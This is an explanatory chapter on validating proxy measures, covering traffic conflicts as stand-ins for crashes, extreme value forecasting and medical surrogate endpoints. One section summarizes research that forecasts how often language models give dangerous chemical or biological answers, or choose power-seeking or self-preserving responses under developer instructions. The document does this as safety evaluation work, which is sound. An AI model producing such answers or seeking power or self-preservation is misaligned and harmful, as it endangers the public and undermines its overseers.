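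In *Validation of surrogate measures of safety* (2021), Johnsson, Laureshyn and D'Agostino tested TTC and PET this way for cyclists and turning motor vehicles. According to Johnsson's thesis, the work began as a much larger study of 26 intersections in seven European countries, but the crash records were inadequate for it. In one model of crashes between cyclists and right-turning vehicles, Denmark appeared to have 6% of Sweden's crash rate after adjusting for traffic, and Belgium 8%. Johnsson attributes such differences mainly to underreporting and small numbers of crashes.

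The researchers therefore kept nine intersections in Denmark, Norway and Sweden and filmed each for at least 24 hours. Because these sites had too few crashes to compare directly, the researchers fitted a crash model to 166 similar intersections and combined its prediction for each site with the site's own crash record, a technique called empirical Bayes. They counted an encounter each time a cyclist and a turning vehicle met.

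The thesis gives an R² for each count, which is the share of the variation in expected crashes that the count accounts for.

| Daily count at each intersection | R² with expected crashes |
|---|---|
| All encounters | 0.73 |
| TTC below 4 seconds | 0.64 |
| TTC below 2 seconds | 0.49 |
| TTC below 1.5 seconds | 0.05 |
| PET below 5 seconds | 0.76 |
| PET below 1 second | 0.00 |

Only the count of encounters with a post-encroachment time (PET) below 5 seconds scored higher than the count of all encounters, and it included 91% of them. On these figures, near misses added no information beyond the number of encounters. The published paper therefore suggests that the correlation between near misses and crashes may come from the number of encounters.

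But nine intersections are too few to settle the comparison. A recalculation from the site values printed in the thesis gives an R² of 0.35 for encounters and 0.60 for TTC below 4 seconds, which reverses their order. The reversal depends on one Swedish intersection that had the most encounters, 369 a day, but only 0.11 expected crashes a year. Without that site, the R² is 0.82 for encounters and 0.70 for TTC. A validator therefore should not assume that a conflict count improves on an exposure count, or that it doesn't.

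Dividing near misses by encounters gives a measure of risk adjusted for exposure. In the crash model, the Danish intersections were the safest, and the Norwegian and Swedish ones were about equally dangerous. The share of encounters with a time to collision (TTC) below 3 seconds followed the same pattern: 9% in Denmark, 16% in Norway and 17% in Sweden. By post-encroachment time (PET), however, Denmark was the most dangerous at every threshold. Johnsson and colleagues concluded that TTC with a threshold of 3 to 4 seconds worked best once they took the number of encounters into account. The agreement between TTC and the crash model is limited evidence, because it covers only three countries and the low Danish crash rate could reflect underreporting.

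The finding also conflicts with the pyramid, which implies that the closest encounters should be the best guide to crashes. Johnsson's likely explanation is the small sample. In a day of filming, each intersection had only about one to three encounters with a TTC below 1.5 seconds, so chance could easily change the ranking. With months of video, a stricter threshold might do better. The 3-to-4-second result is therefore useful for choosing a threshold in short studies, but it isn't evidence that those milder encounters are closer to crashes.

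### A cheaper test of direction

Crash records limited that study, so the same researchers designed a test that doesn't need them for the sites they film. The test takes two kinds of junction that earlier research has ranked by safety and checks whether the proxy ranks them the same way. Johnsson, Laureshyn and D'Agostino (2021) applied it to six intersections in *A relative approach to the validation of surrogate measures of safety*. Three were Dutch, with cycle crossings set apart from the road, and three were Danish, with painted cycle lanes. Earlier studies suggested that the Dutch design was less safe where vehicles turned right, and drivers also crossed the cycle path faster there.

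TTC gave the same ranking. On average, it fell below 3 seconds in 29% of encounters at the Dutch sites and 8% at the Danish ones. The stricter threshold of 1.5 seconds also gave this order, but the difference was small enough to be chance. PET gave the opposite order, falling below 1 second in 18% of encounters at the Dutch sites and 29% at the Danish ones.

A test of this size can expose a poor proxy in days, and many such tests could accumulate evidence faster than a few large ones. It can't show how much safer one design is, because if a proxy is twice as common at one junction, the risk there may be higher by any amount. The result also depends on the accuracy of the ranking the test starts from, and Johnsson acknowledges that high-quality evidence on cycle infrastructure is scarce. A useful version for the city would compare signal plans whose effects on injuries other cities have already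 measured.

### When the total hides the severity

A proxy can pass all these tests and still mislead by giving mild and severe events the same weight, as the conflict count did in the signal example. Even a count of actual crashes can have this problem. The Federal Highway Administration's *Safety Evaluation of Red-Light Cameras* (2005) studied 132 intersections in seven American jurisdictions where cameras photographed drivers who ran red lights. Authorities often install cameras where there have recently been many crashes, and crashes at such places tend to fall afterwards even if nothing is done, so the study used empirical Bayes to estimate how many there would have been without the cameras.

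| Type of crash | Expected without cameras | Observed | Expected with definite injury | Observed with definite injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-angle | 1,542 | 1,163 | 351 | 296 |
| Rear-end | 2,521 | 2,896 | 131 | 163 |
| Both | 4,063 | 4,059 | 482 | 459 |

Right-angle crashes fell by about 25% and rear-end crashes rose by about 15%. Because rear-end crashes were already more common, the two changes almost cancelled out, leaving 4 fewer crashes out of more than 4,000. Anyone who judged the cameras by this total would have concluded that they did nothing. A hard-braking count might well have made them look harmful, since drivers had to brake for lights they would once have run. Hard-braking data have been useful mainly for finding places prone to rear-end crashes, according to *Assessing the Reliability of Hard Braking and Other Vehicle-Based Metrics*, a statement of research needs.

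The cameras slightly reduced the number of injury crashes. Without them, 23% of right-angle crashes would have caused a definite injury, compared with 5% of rear-end crashes, so exchanging right-angle crashes for rear-end ones left 23 fewer injury crashes. The researchers then gave each crash a cost based on its type and whether anyone was hurt, which averaged about $43,000 for right-angle crashes and $28,000 for rear-end crashes. By this measure, the cameras saved about $39,000 per intersection per year, or $50,000 excluding crashes with only property damage, which several jurisdictions underreport.

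Even this analysis could not fully account for the worst crashes. Some intersections had so few fatal and serious crashes that the researchers assigned the same cost to all injury crashes of a given type, whether the injury was minor or fatal. The estimate would therefore miss a change in deaths unless the number of injury crashes also changed.

### A checklist for the city

Li and colleagues cite an earlier proposal that a near miss is a valid proxy if it has a similar cause to the crashes and its frequency is strongly correlated with theirs. The evidence from road safety supports adding stability across places and coverage of severe events. Before adopting a conflict count, the city's validator could carry out four checks:

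- Compare the causes of past crashes with video of the conflicts. If the serious crashes mostly involve drivers who never noticed a red light, and the conflicts mostly involve alert drivers braking in queues, the count measures a different problem.
- Predict crashes from traffic or encounters alone, then add the conflict count. It is useful only if it improves predictions for junctions that the validator left out when fitting the model.
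- Fit the model separately in different districts and years. If the coefficient keeps its sign but changes greatly in size, the count may help to rank junctions, but it cannot support a forecast of how many crashes a new plan will prevent.
- List the crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, and confirm that the sensors detect the matching kind of conflict, including those with pedestrians and cyclists. Report each kind separately, and weight it by the chance of serious injury in any combined score.

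## Estimating crash rates from near misses

A city that has just installed new signal software has no record of crashes under it, but can film close encounters from the first day. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, uses the extremes of something common to estimate how often something rare will happen. Hydrologists use it to estimate how often a river will rise higher than anyone has measured. In road safety, a crash is an encounter in which the time between two road users reaches zero. Researchers measure how quickly encounters become rarer as that time shrinks, then extend the pattern to zero to estimate the crash rate.

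Estimating crashes from a plain conflict count requires a fixed ratio of conflicts to crashes, but the 100-car data showed how much that ratio varies. According to *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (Cavadas, Azevedo and colleagues, 2018), extreme value theory has the advantage of estimating crash risk without a fixed ratio or crash data.

*Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation in peak over threshold* (Yue, Guo and colleagues, 2025) traces the first use of this approach in road safety to a 1996 report by Campbell at the University of Michigan, and credits Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006) with the detailed methods that others then adopted. Songchitruksa's doctoral thesis on the same approach, *Innovative non-crash-based safety estimation*, studied right-angle collisions at intersections with signals. Songchitruksa measured post-encroachment times (PET)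 by hand from eight-hour recordings, because the image-processing software of the day wasn't accurate enough. The estimates had a "promising" relationship with past crash counts but a large variance. In a simulation experiment, a few weeks of observation gave confidence intervals about as narrow as those from three years of crash counts.

### From close encounters to crashes per year

Researchers select the extreme encounters in one of two ways. With block maxima, they divide the recording into equal blocks, such as signal cycles, and keep only the closest encounter in each. With peaks over threshold, they keep every encounter closer than a chosen cut-off. Block maxima discards more data, but it works better when close encounters cluster, as they do in a queue. Songchitruksa used a compromise that keeps the few closest encounters in each block.

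Peaks over threshold relies on a theorem that Pickands published in 1975. For a wide range of distributions, the part beyond a sufficiently extreme cut-off has approximately the same form, the generalized Pareto distribution. If the cut-off is a time to collision (TTC) of c seconds, the chance that a conflict goes at least z seconds beyond it is

P(z) = (1 + ξz/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale, σ, describes how far conflicts typically go beyond the cut-off. The shape, ξ, describes how the tail ends. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−z/σ) and the tail thins at a steady rate. A positive ξ gives a heavier tail, and a negative ξ makes the tail stop at σ/|ξ| seconds beyond the cut-off.

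A conflict becomes a crash when it goes the full c seconds beyond the cut-off, so

crashes per year = conflicts per hour × 8,760 × P(c)

Suppose the city films one junction for 50 hours and records 400 conflicts with a TTC below 1.5 seconds. That is 8 an hour, or about 70,000 a year if the filmed hours are typical of all hours, including the night. The estimated scale is 0.25 seconds. With a shape of −0.10, the chance that a conflict is a crash is (1 − 0.6)^10, or about 1 in 9,500, so the model predicts about 7 crashes a year. With a shape of −0.15, it predicts about one crash every 66 years. At −1/6, the tail ends 1.5 seconds beyond the cut-off, where the TTC is zero, so at that value or below the model implies that crashes cannot happen.

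| Shape, ξ | Expected conflicts below 1.0 s, out of 400 | Expected conflicts below 0.5 s, out of 400 | Predicted crashes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54 | 7 | 174 |
| −0.05 | 49 | 5 | 56 |
| −0.10 | 43 | 2 | 7 |
| −0.15 | 37 | 1 | 0.015 |
| −1/6 | 35 | 0.5 | 0 |

### Why the shape is hard to estimate

The shapes −0.10 and −0.15 give crash rates that differ by a factor of nearly 500. But as the middle columns of the table show, over 50 hours they differ by only about six conflicts below 1 second and one or two below half a second. The count below 1 second would typically vary by six or seven through chance alone, so the video contains almost no information that could distinguish a junction with 7 crashes a year from one with practically none.

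In large samples, the standard error of the shape ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√n, where n is the number of conflicts. For the city it is 0.045, so an estimate of −0.10 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.19 to −0.01. Across that interval, the estimated crash rate ranges from zero to about 70 a year, even if the scale adjusts to fit the same conflicts. With 16 times as much video, 800 hours, it would still range from roughly 2 to 16 a year. Cavadas and colleagues cite a similar standard error, 0.050, for a shape of −0.236 fitted to 463 near misses.

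The city also has to choose the cut-off. If it is too lenient, the sample includes ordinary driving, to which Pickands' theorem doesn't apply, and the estimate is biased. Too strict a cut-off leaves few conflicts. Moving it from 1.5 seconds to 1 second would leave about 43 of the 400 and triple the standard error. Analysts commonly plot the estimates for a range of cut-offs and look for a stretch where they stay steady, or use a fixed percentage of encounters, choosing the closest. Yue and colleagues cite three studies that used 5%, 10% and 12%.

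Their own paper shows how much the choice matters. They used 11 hours of video from three intersections in Surrey, British Columbia, to compare seven ways of setting a PET cut-off. Five were hybrid models, which fit one distribution to the ordinary conflicts and a generalized Pareto distribution to the extreme ones, and estimate the cut-off together with the distributions' parameters. The other two were quantile regression, which in this study selected roughly the closest 15% of encounters and adjusted the cut-off for traffic, and reading plots by eye. They then compared the predictions with three years of rear-end crashes. The table gives five of the seven results, in crashes per year with 95% intervals.

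| | 72 Ave and 128 St | 72 Ave and 132 St | Fraser Hwy and 168 St |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 4.7 (2.6–7.8) | 0.3 (0–1.9) | 3.3 (1.6–6.1) |
| Lognormal hybrid | 5.3 (0–52) | 0.0 (0–2.1) | 3.5 (0–38) |
| Normal hybrid | 6.0 (0–166) | 0.0 (0–2.4) | 3.7 (0–279) |
| Gamma hybrid | 13.2 (0.1–108) | 2.7 (0–27) | 130.5 (3.1–578) |
| Plots read by eye | 23.8 (0.5–390) | 0.2 (0–257) | 357.2 (25–1,268) |
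| Quantile regression | 44.1 (9.7–174) | 6.5 (0–67) | 198.8 (47–648) |

At Fraser Highway, estimates from the same video ranged from 3.5 to 357 crashes a year. The plots led to a cut-off of 0.9 seconds and a shape of −0.19, while the lognormal hybrid gave about 1.6 seconds and −0.48. The hybrid's central estimates are very close to the observed rates, but its intervals are wide, ranging at the first intersection from no crashes to 11 times the observed number.

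A validator without crash records would have to choose a method by how well it fits the near misses, but here fit was an unreliable guide to how well a method predicted crashes. The lognormal hybrid did fit best of the five hybrids, but the second-best, the gamma hybrid, predicted about 40 times too many crashes at Fraser Highway, while the normal hybrid fitted much worse and predicted nearly the right number. Quantile regression matched the observed spread of PET values slightly better than the lognormal hybrid at all three intersections, yet it overpredicted crashes by a factor of 9 or more at each. The safest course is to settle on a method in advance and test it on junctions with known crash rates before using it on one without.

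*A cross-comparison of different extreme value modeling techniques* (Niu, Sayed and colleagues, 2024) compared the main methods at four Surrey intersections. Cut-offs that varied with traffic conditions predicted crash frequency better than fixed ones. Keeping several near misses per block instead of one also helped, especially when extreme near misses were scarce. Neither block maxima nor peaks over threshold was consistently better when the model used a single conflict measure. When it used time to collision and post-encroachment time together, peaks over threshold with a varying cut-off was more accurate overall.

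### Tests against real collisions

Cavadas and colleagues used a driving simulator, which let them compare predicted collisions with actual ones. A hundred volunteers completed 1,287 overtaking manoeuvres and had 9 head-on collisions. The researchers left out the collisions and fitted their model to the 463 manoeuvres that ended with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. The model predicted that 1.95% of critical manoeuvres would end in a head-on collision, and 1.91% did.

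That is a close match, but with only 9 collisions the 95% interval runs from 0.67% to 3.14%, so a much worse prediction could also have fallen inside it. The published interval for the prediction, 1.92% to 1.98%, is only as wide as the random error in a million simulated manoeuvres, so it leaves out the uncertainty in the fitted parameters. The test also required little extrapolation, because about 1 critical manoeuvre in 50 ended in a collision. In the city's example, the model has to estimate the rate of an event that happens in 1 conflict out of 9,500.

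A validator often cares more about how much an intervention changes the crash rate than about the rate itself. In *A comparison of collision-based and conflict-based safety evaluation*, Guo, Zheng and Sayed (2020) used both methods to estimate the effect of lengthening the lane where drivers wait to turn left. A statistical analysis of actual collisions gave an estimated reduction of 56.2% in collisions, and an extreme value model of conflicts gave 63.9%.

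*Before-after safety analysis using extreme value theory* (Zheng, Sayed and Tageldin, 2018) had already reported the conflict estimate of 63.9%, based on time-to-collision measurements at three treated intersections and matched control sites. *A full Bayes approach for traffic conflict-based before–after safety evaluation* (Zheng and Sayed, 2019) then fitted a different extreme value model to data from a left-turn bay project in Surrey, with three treated sites and three controls. The model gave an odds ratio of 0.409, or a reduction of about 59%.

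The agreement is encouraging, but three intersections have too few collisions to test it closely. If 30 collisions were expected at a group of sites and 13 occurred, the reduction would be 57%, with a 95% interval from about 26% to 77%. A conflict estimate anywhere in that range would seem to agree with the collision data. The treatment also worked, so the comparison doesn't show whether the method would have detected a harmful one. Much of this evidence also comes from one city and an overlapping group of researchers.

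Estimates of relative change are less sensitive to error in the shape, because part of the error cancels out. Suppose new signal timings leave the number of conflicts unchanged but lower the scale from 0.25 to 0.22. If the shape is zero both before and after, predicted crashes fall by 56%. If it is −0.10 both times, they fall by 90%. That is still a wide range, but the crash rates the two shapes predict before the change differ by a factor of more than 20. This advantage disappears if the software changes the shape as well, or if the analyst estimates the two shapes separately from small samples.

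Cities have begun to use the method on signal timing. *Before-after safety evaluation of part-time protected right-turn signals* (Howlader, Ali and colleagues, 2024) analysed 654 hours of video from five intersections in Cairns, Australia. Drivers turning right there had a protected phase outside peak hours but had to find gaps in oncoming traffic during peak hours. The model estimated 67% fewer severe crashes between turning and oncoming vehicles and 81% fewer non-severe ones. However, Howlader and colleagues write that the suitability of extreme value models for before-and-after studies "needs to be rigorously tested".

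### Forecasting rare failures of language models

The same mathematics can apply wherever a common measurement approaches a rare failure. A language model may pass a test of a thousand queries and still produce something dangerous once millions of people use it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures from small tests.

Their counterpart to TTC is the elicitation probability, p, the chance that a given query produces the harmful behaviour. A query that the model refuses 999 times out of 1,000 has a p of 0.001, so even a query that has never caused a failure provides information. The researchers convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores in the test. They plot each score against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, fit a straight line, and extend it. A test of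 1,000 queries can then be used to forecast the highest p among 90,000.

A straight line on this plot means that the shape is zero. Jones and colleagues give theoretical reasons for assuming this, and doing so means they don't have to estimate the shape, the parameter that makes the crash forecasts so unstable. If the assumption is wrong, though, no interval around the line will reflect the error. In the city's example, assuming a shape of zero would have given an estimate of 174 crashes a year.

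In the main experiments, the researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and ran them on versions of Anthropic's Claude models. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of several thousand on average. A simpler method, which fitted a log-normal distribution to all the queries instead of only the extremes, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the extreme value method.

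The forecasts did better on some other measures. Predictions of how often queries would pass a danger level that none or almost none had passed in testing were off by an average of about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for the log-normal method. The researchers also forecast whether any of a large set of instructions from app developers would lead the model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers. Their predictions of how often such instructions would occur were off by an average of about one order of magnitude.

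Most of the chemical and biological forecasts predicted the probability of one specific harmful text or keyword, which takes little compute to calculate but is only a proxy for useful instructions. A smaller experiment sampled full answers and looked for the keyword anywhere in them. In 75% of cases, its forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. The largest forecasts covered 500,000 queries, while a popular model handles billions. The test and deployment queries also came from the same source, whereas real attackers adapt their queries to the model.

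### Crashes that near misses don't lead to

All these estimates depend on the rare event lying on the same continuum as the near misses. Cavadas and colleagues describe this as an implicit assumption that the process is smooth enough to extrapolate to levels nobody has observed. This is reasonable for a river, where a record flood is an ordinary flood with more water, but less so for a road, where a crash may have a different cause from the near misses.

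Near misses can be a poor guide to crashes in which the driver never brakes. Most near misses involve someone who reacted, so the tail describes how late alert people react. In the 100-car study, inattention was far more common in crashes with a vehicle ahead than in the milder incidents. Suppose conflicts involving alert drivers at the city's junction have a shape parameter of −1/6, so that the model predicts no crashes. If 1 conflict in 20,000 involves a driver who is looking at a phone and doesn't react at all, the junction will have 3 or 4 crashes a year. The 50 hours of video would have only a 2% chance of including any of these crashes, and the model could fit the other conflicts perfectly and still miss the risk. The same problem arises with a driverless car that brakes smoothly for the pedestrians it detects but sometimes fails to detect one.

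Some crashes have no near-miss measurement. A car that runs off the road, for example, has no TTC with another road user. The zero point also marks contact of any severity, so an estimate of total crashes is a poor guide to the number of fatal ones. Howlader and colleagues partly addressed the severity problem by adding a second measurement, the change in speed that a collision would have caused.

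An intervention can also change how much crash risk a near miss indicates. *Application of Extreme Value Theory for Before-After Road Safety Analysis* (Zheng and Sayed, 2019) examines redesigned right-turn lanes in Penticton, British Columbia, that gave drivers a better view of approaching traffic. The most serious conflicts fell by about 34% overall, but TTC values in merging conflicts became shorter, possibly because drivers became more aggressive when they could see better. A driver who enters a short gap with a clear view may be in less danger than one who enters the same gap without it. TTC alone can't distinguish these cases, so a model that relies on it could overstate the danger of the new design.

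The city can limit these errors by separating its past serious crashes in which someone braked or swerved from those in which nobody did. It can use the tail of the conflict distribution to estimate crashes that follow a late reaction. Crashes in which nobody reacts need a separate estimate, from crash records or from tests that make a driver or sensor miss the hazard.

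## Testing whether changing the proxy changes the outcome

Comparing junctions can't show the city what happens to injuries when software reduces conflicts. To test that, a validator needs past interventions that changed the proxy, along with counts of the outcomes that followed. Medical researchers have worked on this problem for decades, because a drug trial that uses blood pressure or tumour size instead of deaths can finish years earlier. They have also been badly misled by proxies that correlated well with the outcome.

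### Drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats

After a heart attack, many people have premature beats, which are extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. People with frequent premature beats are more likely to die, particularly from a sudden disturbance of the heart's rhythm, or arrhythmia. By the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed premature beats, and many prescribed them because they expected this to prevent deaths.

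The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this expectation. Its researchers recruited people who had survived a heart attack, averaged at least six premature beats an hour, and had mild symptoms or none. Each person first tried one or more of the drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine. If a drug cut the person's premature beats by at least 80%, the researchers randomly assigned that person to the drug or a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew which. The main trial therefore included only people in whom a drug had already improved the proxy, about three-quarters of those recruited.

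The researchers stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial early, in April 1989, because too many people on the drugs were dying. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) reported the deaths over an average of ten months of follow-up.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 people) | Placebo (743 people) |
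|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart conditions | 17 | 5 |
| Causes unrelated to the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

The drugs more than doubled the risk of death, from 3.5% to 8.3%, or about one extra death for every 21 people treated. Most of the extra deaths were from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. The researchers went on testing moricizine but stopped that trial early too, in 1991. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 people on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 people not taking it.

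The proxy probably misled doctors for two reasons. Premature beats are partly a sign of damaged heart muscle, and suppressing them leaves the damage in place. The drugs also slow electrical signals in the heart, which can set off a fatal rhythm in damaged tissue. Neither problem would have appeared in a study of untreated patients, in whom premature beats did predict death. Hsiao and Parast (2026), in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, write that thousands of people had died because of the mistake by the time anyone discovered it.

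Not every medical proxy fails like this. Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025), in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, give the example of Jardiance, a diabetes drug that US regulators approved because it lowered blood glucose. Two years later, a trial showed that it also reduced deaths from heart disease. They contrast it with aducanumab, which cleared plaque from the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease but, by their account, did not help them. Researchers need a way to tell these cases apart before the outcomes are known.

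### Checking a proxy within one trial

In 1989 Ross Prentice proposed a strict definition in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*. A proxy is valid if a test of whether the treatment affects the proxy is also a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Researchers usually turn this into four criteria:

1. The treatment affects the proxy.
2. The treatment affects the true outcome.
3. The proxy is associated with the true outcome.
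4. Once you know a patient's proxy, knowing which treatment the patient received doesn't help you predict the outcome.

The fourth criterion is the surrogacy condition that the city's software violated. Checking it requires a trial that recorded the treatment, the proxy and the outcome for every patient and was large enough to detect an effect on the outcome. But this is the trial the proxy was meant to replace. The criteria can therefore validate a proxy only for a treatment whose effect on the outcome is already known, and using the proxy for the next treatment is an extrapolation.

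A proxy can also easily pass the fourth criterion just because the trial was small. It passes if researchers find no remaining difference between treated and untreated patients, and in a small trial they will often miss a difference that exists.

Treated and untreated patients with the same proxy value may also differ in other ways. Suppose two people both have five premature beats an hour, one on a drug and one on a placebo. The person on the drug might have had 50 without it, and so probably has a more damaged heart. Le Coent, Legrand and Rondeau (2025), in *Tutorial for Surrogate Endpoint Validation Using Joint modeling and Mediation Analysis*, warn that adjusting for something the treatment has changed can bias the comparison in this way, even in a randomised trial.

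Few proxies capture the whole of a treatment's effect, so Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin suggested in 1992 that researchers measure how much they capture. They estimate the treatment's effect on the outcome twice, the second time adjusting for the proxy:

proportion explained = 1 − (adjusted effect / unadjusted effect)

If a drug prevents 20 deaths per 1,000 people, and the figure is 5 after adjusting for the proxy, the proxy explains 75% of the effect. This also needs only one trial with all three measurements, but the result can be hard to interpret. Suppose the drug prevents 30 deaths by improving the proxy and causes 10 in some other way. It prevents 20 deaths overall, so the proxy explains 150% of the effect. If the drug instead causes 40 deaths in that other way, it adds 10 deaths overall and the proxy explains −300%. When the net effect is close to zero, the proportion can take almost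 any value.

The adjusted effect is biased because it compares unlike patients. Le Coent and colleagues therefore use a version of the proportion explained based on survival under three conditions: without the drug, with the drug, and with the drug but with the proxy kept at its no-drug level. The proportion explained is the share of the survival gain that disappears in the third condition. This measure has a clear causal meaning, but nobody can observe a patient in the third condition, so researchers have to estimate survival there from a model with strong assumptions.

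### Comparing effects across many trials

A single trial gives one effect on the proxy and one on the outcome, which is too little to show whether larger effects on the first go with larger effects on the second. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Meta-Analyses of Randomized Experiments*, addressed this by combining many trials. Their method separates two relationships. The individual-level association is between a patient's proxy and that patient's outcome. The trial-level association is between a treatment's effect on the proxy and its effect on the outcome, with each trial counting as one observation. The usual measure is

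trial-level R² = (covariance of the two effects)² / (variance of proxy effects × variance of outcome effects)

An R² of 1 means the effect on the proxy perfectly predicts the effect on the outcome, and 0 means it gives no linear prediction. Premature beats were associated with the outcome in individual patients, and doctors assumed that, across trials, treatment effects on the beats would also be associated with treatment effects on the outcome.

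The surrogate threshold effect turns this relationship into a decision rule. Researchers use the past trials to predict a new treatment's effect on the outcome from its effect on the proxy, and calculate a prediction interval. The threshold is the smallest proxy effect for which every value in that interval is a benefit.

Le Coent and colleagues applied these measures to four trials in advanced ovarian cancer, using progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies, as a proxy for overall survival. The threshold was a hazard ratio of 0.744, so a new treatment would have to cut the rate of progression by at least 26% before they could predict any survival benefit. The trial-level R² was 1.000, with a 95% interval from 0.997 to 1.003, although R² cannot exceed 1. A second method, which used repeated simulations of the data, gave 0.975, with an interval from 0.847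 to 1.

That association is nearly as strong as possible, but all four trials tested the same change, adding the drug adriamycin to two others. Where adriamycin delayed progression more, it also extended life more. A drug that works differently might not show the same relationship.

The city could make the same mistake. Suppose it collects 30 past signal retimings from other cities and finds that injuries typically fell by half as much as conflicts did, with a prediction interval of 8 percentage points either way. The threshold is then a 16% reduction in conflicts. The software in the earlier example reduced conflicts by 27%, so the city would predict 5.5% to 21.5% fewer injuries, but injuries rose by about 10%. The city could not have foreseen this from the data if none of the past retimings had replaced queue conflicts with crossing ones.

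Setting a threshold also requires a fairly large number of trials. With too few, the interval becomes so wide that no realistic proxy effect can pass. The new trial only estimates its effect on the proxy, so a cancer trial that measured a hazard ratio of 0.70, with an interval reaching to 0.85, would not have clearly passed a threshold of 0.744.

### How the average proxy can improve while outcomes get worse

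The city's software and the CAST drugs both produced a surrogate paradox. This paradox can occur even when the proxy causes the outcome and the treatment affects the outcome only through the proxy. Suppose raising the proxy helps everyone, but helps some people much more than others.

| Share of people | Change in proxy | Value of each unit | Change in outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +1 | 0.1 | +0.1 |
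| 10% | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| Average | +0.7 | | −0.11 |

The treatment raises the proxy by one unit for nine in ten people, which improves each person's outcome by 0.1. It lowers the proxy by two units for the other one in ten, whose outcomes worsen by 1 per unit. The average proxy rises by 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so anyone who saw only that average would have approved the treatment, but the average outcome falls by 0.2 − 0.09 = 0.11.

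*Surrogate Measures and Consistent Surrogates* (VanderWeele, 2013) describes three ways the paradox can arise. The treatment may harm the outcome other than through the proxy, as the CAST drugs did. Something else may cause both the proxy and the outcome, as heart damage causes both premature beats and deaths. Or the treatment may improve the proxy in people for whom it has little effect on the outcome and worsen it in people for whom it has a large effect. The table shows an example of this third case, and something similar happened with the city's software and its two types of conflict.

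The third route is hard to detect because a trial can't show who gained and who lost. Each person receives either the treatment or the control, so researchers see each group's average but never one person's change. In *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) consider a range of ways in which people's results under treatment could relate to their results under control, then choose the weighting of the proxy that performs best in the worst case. If the data can't rule out that the proxy points the wrong way, the weight shrinks towards zero. The method also loses some predictive power when the proxy is sound.

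If a validator can identify the vulnerable tenth in advance, reporting the proxy separately for them is a simpler remedy. The city could do this for junctions near schools or crossings with many elderly pedestrians.

### Estimating the risk of a paradox

In recent work, Hsiao and colleagues try to estimate the risk that a treatment harms the outcome when a new study has measured only the proxy. They start from one completed study that measured both. For each arm of that study, they estimate a curve that gives the average outcome at each level of the proxy. They then generate several hundred random variations of the curves, apply them to the proxy values in the new study, and calculate the treatment's effect on the outcome for each variation. They call the share of variations in which the treatment does harm the "resilience probability", so a high value means a high risk, despite the name.

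The researchers' example uses two HIV trials, each comparing two drugs with three. The proxy was the change in CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV attacks, and the outcome was the amount of virus in the blood. The resilience probability was 1.4%. However, the researchers had to choose how far the curves could vary, and one earlier study provides little information about how much the next will differ. When they allowed much larger variations, the risk of harm exceeded 10%. The amount of virus is itself a proxy for illness and death, so a low risk by this measure doesn't establish whether the patients would live longer.

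Hsiao and Parast remove the arbitrary choice by estimating the variation from many past studies. They tested the method on a schizophrenia trial, treating the patients of each of 28 psychiatrists as a separate study and using a short symptom scale as the proxy for a longer one. They held out two psychiatrists. For one, the treatment seemed to improve the short scale and worsen the long one, and the method estimated a 15% risk of a paradox. For the other, both scales improved, and the estimated risk was 2%.

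The order is right, but the standard errors were 35 and 31 percentage points, so the method did not really distinguish the two. This proxy was also easy to test, because the longer scale includes the shorter one's items. The method did better in simulations with ten past studies of 200 people each, but only with flexible curves. In one setting where the true risk was 8%, the average estimate was 8% with flexible curves and 84% with straight lines.

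The city would use such a calculation mainly to learn how different the new software would have to be from past retimings before it did harm. If a small change in the relationship between conflicts and injuries would cause harm, the city should not rely on conflicts alone.

### Combining several proxies into an index

Measuring more than one proxy can close some of the routes to a paradox. Had the city counted the two types of conflict separately and weighted them by injury risk, it would have predicted 441 injury crashes instead of 292. The surrogate index of Athey and colleagues is a general way to choose such weights. It is the expected long-term outcome given everything measured early:

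index = E[outcome | early measurements, background characteristics]

Researchers estimate this formula from a dataset that includes long-term outcomes, such as past administrative records. They then apply it to everyone in a new experiment:

estimated effect = average index with treatment − average index without

The simplest linear version multiplies the treatment's effect on each early measurement by that measurement's weight in predicting the outcome, then adds the results.

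The estimate is correct under three assumptions. First, treatment in the new experiment must be random, or as good as random after adjusting for background characteristics. Second, the early measurements together must capture the treatment's whole effect on the long-term outcome, an assumption called surrogacy. Third, people with the same early measurements and background must have the same expected outcome in the old records as in the new experiment, which Athey and colleagues call comparability. Earlier work on surrogates also relied on comparability but rarely stated it.

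Athey and colleagues tested the index on a Californian job-training programme for welfare recipients in the 1980s. In Riverside county, the programme randomly assigned 4,405 people to training and 1,040 to a control group, and researchers followed their employment for nine years. Training raised average employment over that period by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues tried to recover this figure using only the early quarters of Riverside data, and estimated the index's weights from the records of 13,725 people in three other counties.

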